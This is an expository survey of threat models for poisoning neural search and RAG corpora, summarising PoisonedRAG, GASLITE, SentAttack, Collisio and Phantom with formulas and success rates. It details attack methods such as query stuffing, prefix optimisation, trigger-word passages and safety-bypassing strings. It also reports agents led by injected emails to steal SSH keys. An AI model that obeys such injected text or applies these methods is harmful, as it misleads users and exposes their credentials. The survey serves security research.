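# Threat models for adversarial manipulation of neural search results

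## How embedding-based search works and what a threat model specifies

Embedding-based search finds texts by comparing vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the texts' meaning. A neural network turns every text in a collection into a vector, also called an embedding, and texts about similar things receive similar vectors. The search engine can therefore match a question to a passage that shares almost no words with it. Search products, coding assistants and chatbots that look things up before answering use this technique. Many of them search collections that strangers can add text to, such as Wikipedia or Reddit, and an added text with the right vector can reach the top of other people's results.

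A threat model states what an attacker wants, what they can do and what they know. Claims about attacks on search mean little without one. An attacker who knows the exact wording of one query has a far easier task than one who must manipulate the results for whatever strangers type, so a 90% success rate would mean something different in each case.

### From a query to the top k

Older search engines match words. BM25, the standard formula for this, ranks a passage by the query words it contains. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the weakness with a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*. The passage that answers it calls Sauron a "villain", so a word-based system has trouble finding it. The paper's system compares embeddings instead. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, its top 20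 passages contained an answer for 78.4% of questions, against 59.1% for BM25. BM25 did better on SQuAD, a dataset in which annotators wrote each question while looking at the passage and so reused its words.

A model that searches in this way is a dense retriever. Before any search, a passage encoder turns each passage of the corpus, the collection to be searched, into a vector and stores it in an index. A passage's vector does not depend on the query, so the system computes it once and reuses it for every search. Karpukhin and colleagues cut the English Wikipedia into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words and stored a vector of 768 numbers for each. A query encoder, which in some systems is the same network, turns each query into a vector of the same length. The system scores the stored vectors by their similarity to the query's vector and returns the k passages with the highest scores, where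 k is small, such as 5, 10 or 20. Large systems commonly also save time with approximate nearest-neighbour search, as *Efficient Neural Ranking using Forward Indexes and Lightweight Encoders* (2023) explains.

Two similarity measures are common. The dot product multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so that only their direction counts. Two dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that the question about the bad guy has the vector (0.6, 0.8) and that the corpus holds three passages:

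| Passage | Vector | Dot product with the query |
|---|---|---|
| The actor who played the villain Sauron | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 |
| The films' locations in New Zealand | (1.0, 0.0) | 0.60 + 0.00 = 0.60 |
| A recipe for bread | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.36 + 0.64 = 0.28 |

With k = 1, the system returns the passage about Sauron. Every vector here has length 1, so cosine similarity gives the same scores as the dot product. The scores can differ when vectors have other lengths. If the passage about New Zealand had the vector (2.0, 0.0), its dot product would rise to 1.20 and it would rank first, but its cosine similarity would stay at 0.60.

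Now somebody adds a fourth passage, which the encoder happens to map to (0.6, 0.8). It scores 1.00 and ranks first, and the passage about Sauron drops out of the results. The score does not depend on who wrote the passage or whether it is true. Training on examples taught the encoders to give a question higher similarity to a passage that answers it and lower similarity to other passages. A high score is therefore an estimate of relevance, and *VerTox* (2026) notes that a text can get one by appearing to fit the query while misleading its reader. It is difficult for the attacker to find words that the encoder maps near a chosen point and that still convey the attacker's message.

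In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system combines the user's question and the top k retrieved passages into one prompt, and a language model uses it to write an answer. Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, write the answer as y = G(q, D_q), where q is the query, D_q is the set of retrieved passages and G is the generator, which also draws on its training. An attacker who wants to control y must meet two conditions, which Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, call the retrieval condition (the inserted text must be among the top k) and the generation condition (the language model must give the attacker's answer when given that text as context). An attacker targeting a plain search engine needs to meet only the retrieval condition, although a human reader then sees the passage itself and may distrust it.

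### Poisoning the corpus and poisoning the training data

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines data poisoning as an attack at the training stage, in which the attacker inserts or modifies training samples and the model learns something harmful from them. *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) explicitly distinguishes this from corpus poisoning, in which the attacker changes only the collection that the retriever searches, not the retriever itself. An inserted passage can take effect as soon as the system indexes it, with no retraining, and it loses its effect when the operator deletes it. The attack also works when the retriever comes from a large company whose training data no outsider could touch. However, Arzanipour and colleagues use "data poisoning" for precisely this insertion of documents into a knowledge base.

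Insertion is more realistic for some collections than for others. Zhong and colleagues point to Wikipedia and Reddit, where the public writes the content. Zou and colleagues add fake news, malicious websites and insiders with access to a company's private documents, and they cite an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, mention open-source documentation and customer-service records, which a firm may index without thinking of its customers as authors. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) observes that nobody can check every page a web search might retrieve. Nouyep, Salva and Puys (2026), in *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, catalogued threats from 43 publications and found them concentrated at ingestion, the stage at which documents enter the system. This finding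 reflects what researchers have studied, not how often attacks occur in practice. *ToxicRAG* (2026) assumes that the attacker can write to the corpus and leaves open whether any particular deployment allows it.

The term "corpus poisoning" has no settled meaning. In *Led to Mislead*, Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026) reserve it for attacks that degrade retrieval in general by corrupting either the training corpus or the retrieval corpus. They distinguish these from "query-targeted" attacks, which promote one chosen document for a given query. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) fits their definition of corpus poisoning, since its attacker floods the results with high-ranking but uninformative documents. The survey *Robust Neural Information Retrieval* (2024) gives nearly the opposite definition, inserting texts built to target a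 specific query. *VerTox* applies the term to any manipulation of retrieval through injected documents.

The broad sense is the most useful because it covers only how an attack works, so the attacker's aim can be stated separately. The narrow definitions separate attacks that work in the same way. For example, Bigdeli and colleagues classify the attack by Zhong and colleagues as general degradation, but the experiments also include passages that open with a fixed piece of misinformation, which is promotion of chosen content in the ordinary sense.

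### Goal, capability and knowledge

Most papers in this field describe the attacker under these three heads, though they fill them in differently.

Ben-Tov and Sharif split the attacker's goal into visibility (the adversarial passage appears among the top results for the targeted queries) and informativeness (the passage conveys the attacker's message). Their passages consist of a fixed message, called the payload, followed by a suffix optimised to raise the similarity score. Bigdeli and colleagues instead use "payload" for the whole document that the attacker wants to promote. Stealth is an optional third aim. A suffix optimised only for similarity tends to read as gibberish, which a filter for unnatural text can catch, so an attacker who expects such a filter must also make the passage fluent. In RAG, the attacker also aims to influence the generated answer. Arzanipour and colleagues distinguish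 attackers who want false or harmful output from those who want the output to include particular content, such as a brand name.

An attacker may also want to hide a document. *Robust Neural Information Retrieval* describes ranking attacks that lower a document's position by altering it, which requires control over that document. An attacker who can only insert passages has to outrank the one they want to hide. Pushing the first-ranked passage off a list of ten takes ten insertions that all outscore it, whereas promotion takes only one passage in the top ten.

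Capability covers what the attacker may change. The attacker in *VerTox* can add documents but cannot alter existing ones or the retrieval software. The attacker in *Led to Mislead* owns one document and, like a website owner, can add text around the original wording before the search engine indexes it. The budget is the number of passages an attacker may insert, and papers count it differently. *ToxicRAG* allows one document per target question. Zou and colleagues insert five per question, or fifty for ten questions. Zhong and colleagues insert up to 500 to cover queries of every kind.

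Ben-Tov and Sharif point out that an attacker who posts to a website controls the text but not how the retriever splits it into tokens, the short strings of characters that a neural network reads. Different sequences of tokens can spell the same text, so an attack that tunes tokens may fail when the retriever splits the posted text again. Their threat model therefore gives the attacker control over text only, and they criticise Zhong and colleagues for assuming control over tokens.

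An attacker may know a lot about one part of a search system and nothing about the rest. Threat models usually start with what the attacker knows about the retriever. A white-box attacker has its weights and can compute how a change of wording would move a passage's vector. NIST defines white-box more strictly, as full knowledge of the system including its training data, but papers on retrieval generally mean only the retriever's weights. White-box access is a plausible assumption because many systems run on public models. Zou and colleagues give the example of ChatRTX, a RAG framework from Nvidia that uses a freely downloadable retriever by default. They also cite Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that security should not depend on keeping the design secret. White-box tests also show how badly a system can fail in the worst case.

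"Black-box" means that the attacker lacks the model's weights, but papers differ on what other access the attacker has. Some allow unlimited queries to the system, while *Divide and Doubt* (2026) gives the attacker no feedback, so the attacker has to practise on public embedding models.

| Work | What the black-box attacker gets from the target system |
|---|---|
| Arzanipour and colleagues | Outputs for any query the attacker submits |
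| Bigdeli and colleagues | The order of the results for submitted queries, without the scores |
| *Beyond Explicit Refusals* | The final answer to submitted queries |
| Zou and colleagues | Nothing: no queries to the retriever or the language model |
| *Divide and Doubt* | Nothing: no rankings, scores, weights or gradients |

An attacker without access to the target model can still build passages against a substitute model and hope that they work on the target. Zhong and colleagues saw almost no transfer between retrievers, but *VerTox* reports strong transfer.

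A threat model also specifies what the attacker knows about the corpus. Ben-Tov and Sharif assume the attacker cannot read it, because collections such as Wikipedia change constantly. Zou and colleagues also assume no read access. Arzanipour and colleagues define four types of adversary by their access to the model and knowledge of the data. These range from an "unaware observer", who only sends queries, to an "aware insider", who sees the model's internals and knows some or all of the documents or training data. Their scheme does not cover what the attacker knows about users' queries. This is a serious omission for insertion attacks, because an inserted passage must be close to particular queries to have any effect.

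### One objective, many targets

Ben-Tov and Sharif give a formula general enough to hold most of these attacks. In words: choose at most B passages so as to maximise the probability that, for a query drawn at random from the targeted ones, at least one of the chosen passages enters the top k. In symbols:

$$\max_{A,\;|A|\le B}\;\Pr_{q\sim D}\big[\,A\cap \mathrm{Top}_k(q \mid P\cup A)\neq\emptyset\,\big]$$

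P is the original corpus, A is the set of inserted passages, B is the budget, and D is the distribution of targeted queries. Top_k(q | P ∪ A) is the set of k passages that the retriever returns for the query q after A is added to the corpus. A threat model can also place further constraints on A, for instance that every passage must contain the payload.

Changing D alone yields the main kinds of attack. If D puts all its weight on one query, the attack is a single-query attack, and the probability for a given set of passages is either 0 or 1. If D covers every query about one subject, such as a public figure, it is a concept attack. Such queries can be worded in endless ways, so the attacker works from a sample and needs passages that also succeed on queries outside it. If D covers whatever people ask a search engine, from finance to art, the attack is universal. Arzanipour and colleagues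 define a trigger-based attack, in which D contains only queries that include one of a set of trigger words.

Ben-Tov and Sharif label these levels by what the attacker knows about the queries. An attacker who "Knows All" has the complete list of targeted queries, often just one. An attacker who "Knows What" has the subject and a sample of queries about it, which may be synthetic. An attacker who "Knows (Almost) Nothing" has a sample of queries from a broad mixture of subjects and wants to target the other queries in that mixture. Ben-Tov and Sharif regard the middle case as the realistic one because people who promote content usually care about an audience interested in a subject and cannot control how that audience phrases its questions.

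The labels combine which queries an attacker targets with what the attacker knows about them, though the two can vary independently. An attacker may target every possible query without having any example queries, which makes the attack query-free. *MIRAGE* (2025) distinguishes knowing queries "at the instance level", meaning their exact wording, from knowing their topics, and assumes its attacker knows neither.

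The two-dimensional example shows why a broader D makes the task harder. Suppose we add a second query, about baking, with the vector (−0.8, 0.6). It is perpendicular to the query about the bad guy, and the bread recipe scores 0.96 on it. An inserted passage with a vector of length 1 can match either query perfectly, but if it must score equally on both, its highest possible score is 0.71 on each, halfway between them. That is below the genuine passage's score for each query, so with k = 1 the inserted passage is not retrieved for either. Inserting two passages, one matched to each query, puts an inserted passage first for both. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and how many queries one passage can cover there has to be determined by experiment.

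Attackers cannot maximise the formula directly, because they do not know P and know D only through a sample at best. In practice, they raise the similarity between their passages and the sample queries. Choosing the best set of several passages is also hard. Ben-Tov and Sharif relate it to set cover, a problem for which no efficient exact method is known. Like Zhong and colleagues before them, they divide the sample into groups of similar queries and build one passage for each group.

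### How papers count success

The probability in the formula can be estimated by appeared@k, the share of test queries for which at least one adversarial passage is among the top k results. If 10 of 40 queries return such a passage in the top ten, appeared@10 is 25%. Unless the attacker knows every targeted query in advance, the test should use held-out queries, which are queries that weren't used to build the passages. Otherwise appeared@k measures how well the attacker fitted the passages to the sample, and may not predict how often they would appear for new queries.

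Attack success rate (ASR) is a looser term for the share of attempts that succeed by whatever criterion a paper adopts. Zhong and colleagues use it for the quantity that Ben-Tov and Sharif call appeared@k, as does *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026), with k = 20. Zou and colleagues instead count an attempt as successful if the generated answer contains the attacker's target answer as a string of characters. These two measures differ widely in one of Zou and colleagues' tests, where they inserted only copies of the target question. The retriever fetched the copies every time, but the language model gave the target answer in 3% of cases on Natural Questions.

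Even two criteria for the generated answer can give different results. Suppose an attacker wants the system to name Tim Cook as head of OpenAI, an example from Zou and colleagues, and the system replies that some sources name Tim Cook but that Sam Altman holds the post. String matching counts this as a success because the reply contains the target answer. *Divide and Doubt* counts it as a failure because it also requires the correct answer to be absent.

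The poisoning rate is the number of adversarial passages divided by the number of passages in the corpus, so the same budget gives a higher rate in a smaller corpus. Ben-Tov and Sharif test their attacks on MS MARCO, a collection of about 8.8 million web passages, where ten insertions give a rate of 10 / 8,800,000, or about 0.00011%. The same ten passages in FiQA, a collection of some 57,000 texts about finance, would give about 0.018%, roughly 150 times as much.

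## One known question: PoisonedRAG and later single-query attacks

The narrowest attack targets one question whose exact wording the attacker knows. Later work usually takes PoisonedRAG, which Zou and colleagues published in 2024, as its reference point. Its attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, and wants a RAG system to give that answer to anyone who asks it. The answer might recommend a particular brand or claim that a healthy company faces bankruptcy.

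The attacker can insert N texts for each question and otherwise has no access to the system, except that a white-box attacker has the retriever's weights. For M questions Q₁ to Q_M with wrong answers R₁ to R_M, the attacker chooses the set A of inserted texts so as to reach

$$\max_{A}\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\big[\,G(Q_i,\ \mathrm{Top}_k(Q_i\mid P\cup A))=R_i\,\big]$$

The bracket counts as 1 when the generator G, given the top k passages, produces the wrong answer, and as 0 otherwise.

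### A passage in two parts

Zou and colleagues built each text from two parts, one for each of their two conditions. One part, the payload, serves the generation condition. The attacker gave GPT-4 the question and the wrong answer and had it write a passage of about 30 words supporting that answer. The attacker then gave a language model this passage as its only context and asked the question. If the model did not give the wrong answer, GPT-4 wrote another passage. This took between 1.2 and 2.7 attempts on average, depending on the dataset. The reasoning is that a passage that produces the wrong answer by itself will probably still produce it when other passages are present.

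To meet the retrieval condition, the black-box attacker pastes a copy of the question in front of the payload, a technique called query stuffing. The attacker does not need to know the retriever, because a text that contains the question usually has a vector close to the question's vector, whichever retriever is used. The white-box attacker starts from the same copy and then replaces its tokens one by one, using the retriever's gradients to choose replacements that raise the similarity. This takes about 26 seconds per text, compared with about a millionth of a second for pasting.

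The paper's comparisons show what each part contributes. In every case below, the attacker inserted five texts per question and the system retrieved five passages. Each cell gives the share of retrieved passages that came from the attacker, followed by the ASR, judged on the generated answer.

| Inserted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 100%, ASR 3% | 100%, ASR 6% | 100%, ASR 2% |
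| The payload only | 48%, ASR 69% | 99%, ASR 100% | 36%, ASR 57% |
| The question, then the payload | 96%, ASR 97% | 100%, ASR 99% | 89%, ASR 91% |

Stuffing made a large difference on two of the datasets and none on HotpotQA, where the retriever found the bare payload almost every time. HotpotQA's questions combine facts from more than one Wikipedia article, so few genuine passages probably match a question as well as a short text that answers all of it in one place. On MS MARCO, the bare payloads filled fewer than two of the five places on average but still changed more than half of the answers.

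White-box access did not clearly raise ASR. With the same language model, Google's PaLM 2, the white-box attack reached 97%, 94% and 90% on the three datasets. Zou and colleagues suspect that the token replacements slightly damaged the meaning of some texts, and that an intact copy of the question also makes the model more likely to give the attacker's answer.

### What the PoisonedRAG figures measure

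The corpora contained 2,681,468 texts (Natural Questions), 5,233,329 (HotpotQA) and 8,841,823 (MS MARCO). Zou and colleagues attacked ten questions at a time and repeated this ten times with new questions, for a total of 100 per dataset, all with short factual answers. Without an attack, the system answered 70%, 80% and 83% of them correctly, respectively. Across eight language models, the black-box attack's success rate ranged from 88% to 97% on Natural Questions, from 93% to 99% on HotpotQA and from 89% to 96% on MS MARCO. They also read answers by hand to check the string matching, which lowered the rate for GPT-4 on Natural Questions from 97% to 92%.

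These models, which include GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA-2 and Vicuna, date from 2023 or earlier. The ASR figures therefore show how that generation responded to false passages, and a current model might respond differently. The retrieval figures do not depend on the language model.

A larger corpus offered little protection. Zou and colleagues repeated the attack on a Wikipedia collection of 21,015,324 passages, where the black-box ASR was 95%, 100% and 94% for questions from the three datasets.

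The number of inserted texts mattered more. With five texts inserted and five retrieved, the attacker had written nearly everything the language model read. When Zou and colleagues retrieved more than five texts, genuine passages entered the context and the ASR fell. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested the same stuffing method on Natural Questions with one inserted text per question. The ASR with LLaMA-2-7B was 58%, compared with the 97% Zou and colleagues reported for the same model with five texts.

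Several later attacks work under this harder condition. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one text per query, on the grounds that a single insertion is easier to make and harder to notice. *ToxicRAG* sets the same limit. Its attacker tests each document on a substitute language model before inserting it, much as Zou and colleagues did, but does not test whether any retriever would find it.

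### Why one query is an easy target

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested retrieval separately from generation. They drew 50 queries at random from MS MARCO and inserted one passage for each into the corpus of 8.8 million passages. The payload was a toxic statement from an existing dataset, with no particular connection to the query. Without a suffix, the payload never reached the top ten on any of nine retrievers. The table shows the results of adding a suffix filled with the query, and of adding one optimised with the earlier method of Zhong and colleagues.

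| Retriever | Stuffing: in the top 10 | Stuffing: ranked first | Zhong and colleagues' method: in the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | 59% | 27% | 35% |
| MiniLM | 33% | 10% | 100% |
| GTR-T5 | 57% | 29% | 27% |
| MPNet (cosine version) | 33% | 6% | 100% |
| Arctic | 90% | 84% | 100% |
| Contriever | 96% | 59% | 49% |
| Contriever-MS | 59% | 14% | 73% |
| ANCE | 31% | 6% | 100% |
| MPNet (dot-product version) | 45% | 12% | 98% |

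Ben-Tov and Sharif's own optimiser, GASLITE, repeatedly swaps tokens in the suffix to raise the similarity. It put the passage first for every query on all nine retrievers. It also put a passage in the top ten every time on three newer embedding models, two of them built from large language models. The older method did worse than plain stuffing on E5, GTR-T5 and Contriever. Ben-Tov and Sharif attribute this mainly to the tokenisation problem, in which the retriever split the finished text into different tokens from the ones the method had optimised.

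Stuffing looks much weaker in Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests than in PoisonedRAG, even with the same retriever (ANCE) and corpus (MS MARCO). Zou and colleagues' stuffed texts filled 91% of the top five places, while Ben-Tov and Sharif's reached the top ten for only 31% of queries. The most likely reason is the payload. A passage written as an answer to the question already has a vector close to the question's, whereas an unrelated insult pulls the vector away and the copied query has to compensate. The position of the copied query probably matters less, since Zou and colleagues saw little change when they moved it from the start of the text to the end. Stuffing is therefore often enough to plant a false answer, but an attacker who wants to show readers something unrelated to their query is more likely to need optimisation.

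Geometry explains why optimisation succeeds so completely. For a set Q of sample queries, Ben-Tov and Sharif's attacker maximises the average similarity between the passage p and the queries. With e(·) for a text's vector and the dot product as the measure, the average simplifies:

$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q} e(q)\cdot e(p)\;=\;\Big(\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q} e(q)\Big)\cdot e(p)$$

The attacker only has to align the passage with the average of the query vectors. With a single query, that average is the query's own vector, so the attacker doesn't have to compromise between different queries, such as the earlier ones about the bad guy and baking.

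The passage enters the top k if its score exceeds that of the k-th best genuine passage, so it doesn't need to match that vector perfectly. On MiniLM, the mean cosine similarity to the query was 0.02 for the payload alone, 0.62 with stuffing and 0.97 with the optimised suffix. Since the maximum is 1, genuine passages have almost no room to score higher than the optimised ones. On Contriever, which is scored by dot product and so has no fixed maximum, the optimised passages averaged 3.45 and the stuffed ones 1.41.

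Chang and colleagues measured the similarity score of the fifth-ranked genuine document, which an inserted passage has to beat, and called it the "corpus competition level". On MS MARCO it averaged 0.75 for queries where their attack succeeded and reached 0.82 where it failed. On NFCorpus, a small medical collection, it was about 0.64 and the attack never failed. They found no visible relation between corpus size and attack success. For a single query, then, the poisoning rate is a poor guide to difficulty, because the inserted passage competes only with the few documents that best answer the query, however many documents on other subjects the corpus contains.

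### Attacks through an API or a results list

GASLITE needs the retriever's weights, which companies such as OpenAI do not publish for their embedding models. Chang and colleagues showed that an attacker can optimise without them. They study indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker places instructions to the language model in a document that the system will retrieve. Their attacker inserts one document per query and cannot read the corpus or any model's weights, but can send texts to the embedding model through its public interface and receive the vectors. This is more access than the black-box attacker in PoisonedRAG has, and the attacker must also know which embedding model the target uses.

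The attack puts a short optimised prefix, ten tokens by default, in front of the payload. It finds the prefix with the cross-entropy method, a standard search procedure based on random sampling:

1. Draw 5,000 candidate prefixes at random.
2. Embed each one together with the payload and compute its cosine similarity to the query.
3. Keep the best 20% and shift the sampling probabilities towards the tokens that these contain.
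4. Repeat for 30 rounds and use the best prefix found.

This search makes at most 150,000 calls to the embedding model. Chang and colleagues put the price at $0.21 per target query for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small or Voyage AI's voyage-3.5-lite, and at up to $0.76 for Alibaba's text-embedding-v4. With open models, the search took 1.6 to 7.6 minutes on one H100 data-centre graphics processor.

They report near-100% retrieval over 11 benchmarks and 8 embedding models, but they did not test every model on every benchmark. They ran the 11 benchmarks, with 100 queries each, on one open model, gte-modernbert-base, and compared the eight models only on FiQA, a finance collection. On FiQA, seven models returned the inserted document in the top five for every query, and OpenAI's did so for 90%. On seven of the benchmarks, prefixes of five to ten tokens gave nearly perfect results. MS MARCO and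 ArguAna, a collection of arguments, were harder, with retrieval typically above 80% at around 15 tokens. Stuffing achieved only about 20% on ArguAna, and the bare payload never reached the top five on any benchmark.

A wrong guess about the embedding model can ruin the attack. Prefixes optimised on a small Qwen3 model worked on OpenAI's model for only 10% of queries. Prefixes built on OpenAI's model did better, averaging 74% across the eight targets.

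Chang and colleagues also tested the attack on software agents that could search the Enron email archive and run code. In a system of several cooperating agents based on GPT-4o, one inserted email containing both the optimised prefix and a copy of the user's question led to the theft of SSH keys, the credentials for logging in to other computers, in 80% of trials. Plain stuffing led to the theft in 56% of trials. The system retrieved both kinds of email every time, so the difference in this task arose from how the agents treated the text after retrieval. With a single GPT-4o agent, the optimised emails succeeded in only 2% to 4% of trials.

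*SentAttack* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with even less access, who can submit queries and see the ten documents returned, but not vectors or scores. The attacker wants to promote a particular document, such as an advertisement, that the retriever currently ranks far down the list.

The attacker first trains a substitute retriever. They submit a set of training queries, then submit each returned document as a query, so that one training query leads to as many as 100 documents. The substitute learns to score the ten documents returned for the original query above the rest. For the target query, the attacker collects related documents in the same way, groups them by their vectors and selects five from different groups. They join the document they want to promote to each of the five, because the genuine text supplies relevance that the promoted document lacks. They then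 replace words in the five resulting candidates with synonyms chosen using the substitute's gradients.

Wei and colleagues tested 300 queries from each of two MS MARCO collections. On the collection of full documents, the attack moved documents into the top ten 55.4% of the time when they started at ranks 101 to 200, 51.9% at ranks 201 to 1,000, and 34.9% below rank 1,000. The best earlier method achieved 24.4% in this last group. Joining documents alone achieved 4.5% there, and replacing words alone achieved 15.6%, so the method depends on combining the two. For the collection of short passages, Wei and colleagues report success rates only for reaching the top 100, which are weak evidence about a RAG system that reads ten passages.

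SentAttack's success rates are well below those of Chang and colleagues, but the tasks differ. SentAttack has to promote a whole document that started far from the query, and it restricts replacements to near-synonyms to keep the text readable. Lack of access to the target's weights explains little of the gap. On a mixed set of documents, a version of SentAttack that used the target retriever succeeded 38.8% of the time, compared with 35.2% with the substitute.

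### When the user words the question differently

All of these attackers know the query, but real attackers rarely know exactly what somebody will type. *MIRAGE* argues that this dependence on the query limits the use of PoisonedRAG and similar attacks where the user's intent is unknown. Ben-Tov and Sharif call single-query attacks "over-simplistic" for the same reason. An attacker may foresee the question but not its wording, or may not foresee the question at all. These two cases need different evidence, because tests with paraphrases address only the first.

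Zou and colleagues ran such a test, though they presented it as a defence in which the system rewords each question before searching. GPT-4 wrote five paraphrases of each target question, for example by replacing "CEO" with "Chief Executive Officer" and changing the sentence around it, while the inserted texts stayed the same. The black-box ASR fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO.

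Later attacks lost less to paraphrasing. *One Shot Dominance* (2025), which inserts one text per question, reports that its ASR with GPT-4 fell from 84% to 82% on MS MARCO and from 75% to 74% on Natural Questions. On HotpotQA it rose from 86% to 91%, which suggests that differences of a few points in this test are noise. *CodePoisonRAG* (2026) applies the idea to systems that retrieve code examples for a programming assistant. Paraphrasing the 85 target queries lowered their mean similarity to the inserted items from 0.77 to 0.72, but all 85 items stayed in the top three, and successful attacks fell only from 79 to 78.

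Chang and colleagues found that paraphrasing the query lowered retrieval of texts with optimised prefixes by less than 10% on most datasets, even though the attacker fits each prefix to a single vector. The loss disappeared when the attacker optimised against several paraphrases together.

The rewordings in these tests stayed close to the original question. Lazzaro, Mura and colleagues (2025) tested more varied wording on image search in *Poison once, fool many*. In their setup, a model maps captions and images into the same vector space, and the attacker inserts an image with small pixel changes that move its vector towards a query. The datasets have several captions for each image, so they used one as the query the attacker knew and the others as users' queries. This is a harder test than a paraphrase because two captions of the same photograph can mention different details.

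The effect depended heavily on the model. On Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, with the smaller of two limits on pixel changes, the inserted image ranked first with CLIP-ViT for 100% of the known captions and 89.2% of the others. With BLIP-2, a more accurate retriever, it ranked first for 85.2% of the known captions and 31.0% of the others, and in the top five for 98.8% and 80.7%. Lazzaro and colleagues suggest that BLIP-2 aligns images and text more tightly, so small changes in wording matter more.

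Their own attack, Collisio, is meant to recover the loss. It generates up to 15 variants of the known query and fits the image to all of them at once. The variants come from synonyms, a language model's rewordings, or captions of the images that the target system returns for the known query. With CLIP-ViT, the best version raised first-place success on the other captions from 89.2% to 94.0%. With BLIP-2, the best version reached 38.6% but required access to the target system's results. Rewordings by a language model, which need no such access, reached at most 32.3%. In one BLIP-2 test, using 15 variants lowered success to 24.3%, although Lazzaro and colleagues state that adding variants always helps.

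These numbers do not carry over directly to text. The image attacker can change each pixel only slightly, whereas someone who writes a passage can include the question, several rewordings and a plausible answer. But Collisio shows that robustness to wording depends on the retriever. The tests on text mostly leave this open because each used only one or a few retrievers.

Software agents complicate these attacks further because they often write their own search queries. In one of Chang and colleagues' email tasks, rewriting the query cut the retrieval of stuffed emails to 56%, but the agent still retrieved emails with the optimised prefix every time. PoisonedRAG was also less effective against an agent that chose its own searches, with an ASR of 72%, 58% and 52% on the three datasets, but Zou and colleagues did not establish how much of the drop was due to the wording of the queries.

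Whether an attacker can foresee the question depends on the setting. Anyone can guess that many people will ask a search engine who runs a well-known company. The ten target questions in the email experiment would be harder to guess, because Chang and colleagues had a language model derive them from the user's own mail history, which an outsider would not have.

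## Questions that share a trigger word or a topic label: Phantom and related attacks

A concept attack targets queries that share a subject, whatever words they use. An attacker can instead target queries that contain a particular word. Queries containing "credit" include questions about credit cards, tax credits and the closing credits of a film, but not a question that asks about borrowing money without using the word. An attacker can also target a group that someone else has defined, such as the queries that a benchmark lists under one topic. The choice of group changes the attacker's task, because a dense retriever compares meanings and cannot directly check whether a query contains a word.

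### Phantom: one document for one word

*Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who picks a word or name that people often type, such as a brand. The attacker wants one inserted passage to appear in the top k results for every query that contains this trigger word, and for no other queries. The main target is a chatbot that searches the files on its user's computer. An attacker could get a document onto that computer through a spam email or a malicious download, without seeing the other files. The basic attack assumes access to the weights of both the retriever and the language model.

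The passage opens with a prefix optimised for retrieval and ends with the payload, an instruction to the language model, for example to disparage the brand. If the model would not otherwise follow the instruction, the attacker inserts a second optimised string between the prefix and the payload to overcome the model's safety training.

To build the prefix, the attacker takes n ordinary queries q₁ to qₙ that lack the trigger word t, makes a copy of each with t added at the end, and looks for a passage p that minimises

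$$L(p)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\,e(q_i)\cdot e(p)\;-\;e(q_i\oplus t)\cdot e(p)\,\Big]$$

where ⊕ joins two texts. The first product penalises similarity to the ordinary queries, and the second rewards similarity to the same queries with the trigger word. A concept attack has only the reward. If its passage also turns up for queries about other subjects, its objective does not count that against it.

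With the dot product as the measure, the sum simplifies:

$$L(p)=-\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[e(q_i\oplus t)-e(q_i)\big]\Big)\cdot e(p)$$

The large bracket is the average shift that the trigger word causes in a query's vector. Phantom's attacker aligns the passage with this shift, whereas a concept attacker aligns it with the average of the target queries.

A two-dimensional example shows the difficulty. Suppose a query has the vector (0.6, 0.8) and the trigger word moves it to (0.8, 0.6). A passage at (0.8, 0.6) scores 1.00 on the query with the trigger word but also 0.96 on the query without it, so it would probably appear for both. A passage at (0.71, −0.71), in the direction of the shift, has the widest gap between the two scores possible for a vector of length 1. But it scores only 0.14 with the trigger word and −0.14 without it, so almost any genuine passage on the subject would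 outrank it. With cosine similarity, the attacker has to compromise between a high score on the query with the trigger word and a wide gap between the scores. The dot product allows both, since a vector ten times as long as the second passage's, in the same direction, would score 1.41 and −1.41.

The trigger word therefore has to move query vectors far enough, and not every word does. Chaudhari and colleagues tried 198 words from MS MARCO's queries. For each word, they measured the distance between the average vector of 50 queries that contained it and the average vector of 50 that did not. This distance predicted reasonably well whether the attack would work, so an attacker can screen words before building the attack. About half of the words met the study's low bar for success, which was that the attack succeeded more than once.

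### How often the document appears

In the main tests, Chaudhari and colleagues inserted one passage into the MS MARCO collection, a poisoning rate of about 0.00001%. They took 25 real queries that contained the trigger word, repeated each experiment three times, and counted how often the passage reached the top five. With the retriever Contriever and eight trigger words, including "iPhone", "Amazon" and "BMW", the passage reached the top five for 89% to 100% of the queries. This is a fair test of generalisation because the attacker had built the passage from queries with the word added at the end, not from natural questions about the brand.

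Two other retrievers were more resistant: DPR, by Karpukhin and colleagues, and Contriever-MS, which is Contriever further trained on MS MARCO.

| Retriever | "Xbox" | "Netflix" | "LeBron James" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 89.3% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| Contriever-MS | 52.0% | 60.0% | 93.3% |
| DPR | 63.3% | 70.7% | 38.0% |

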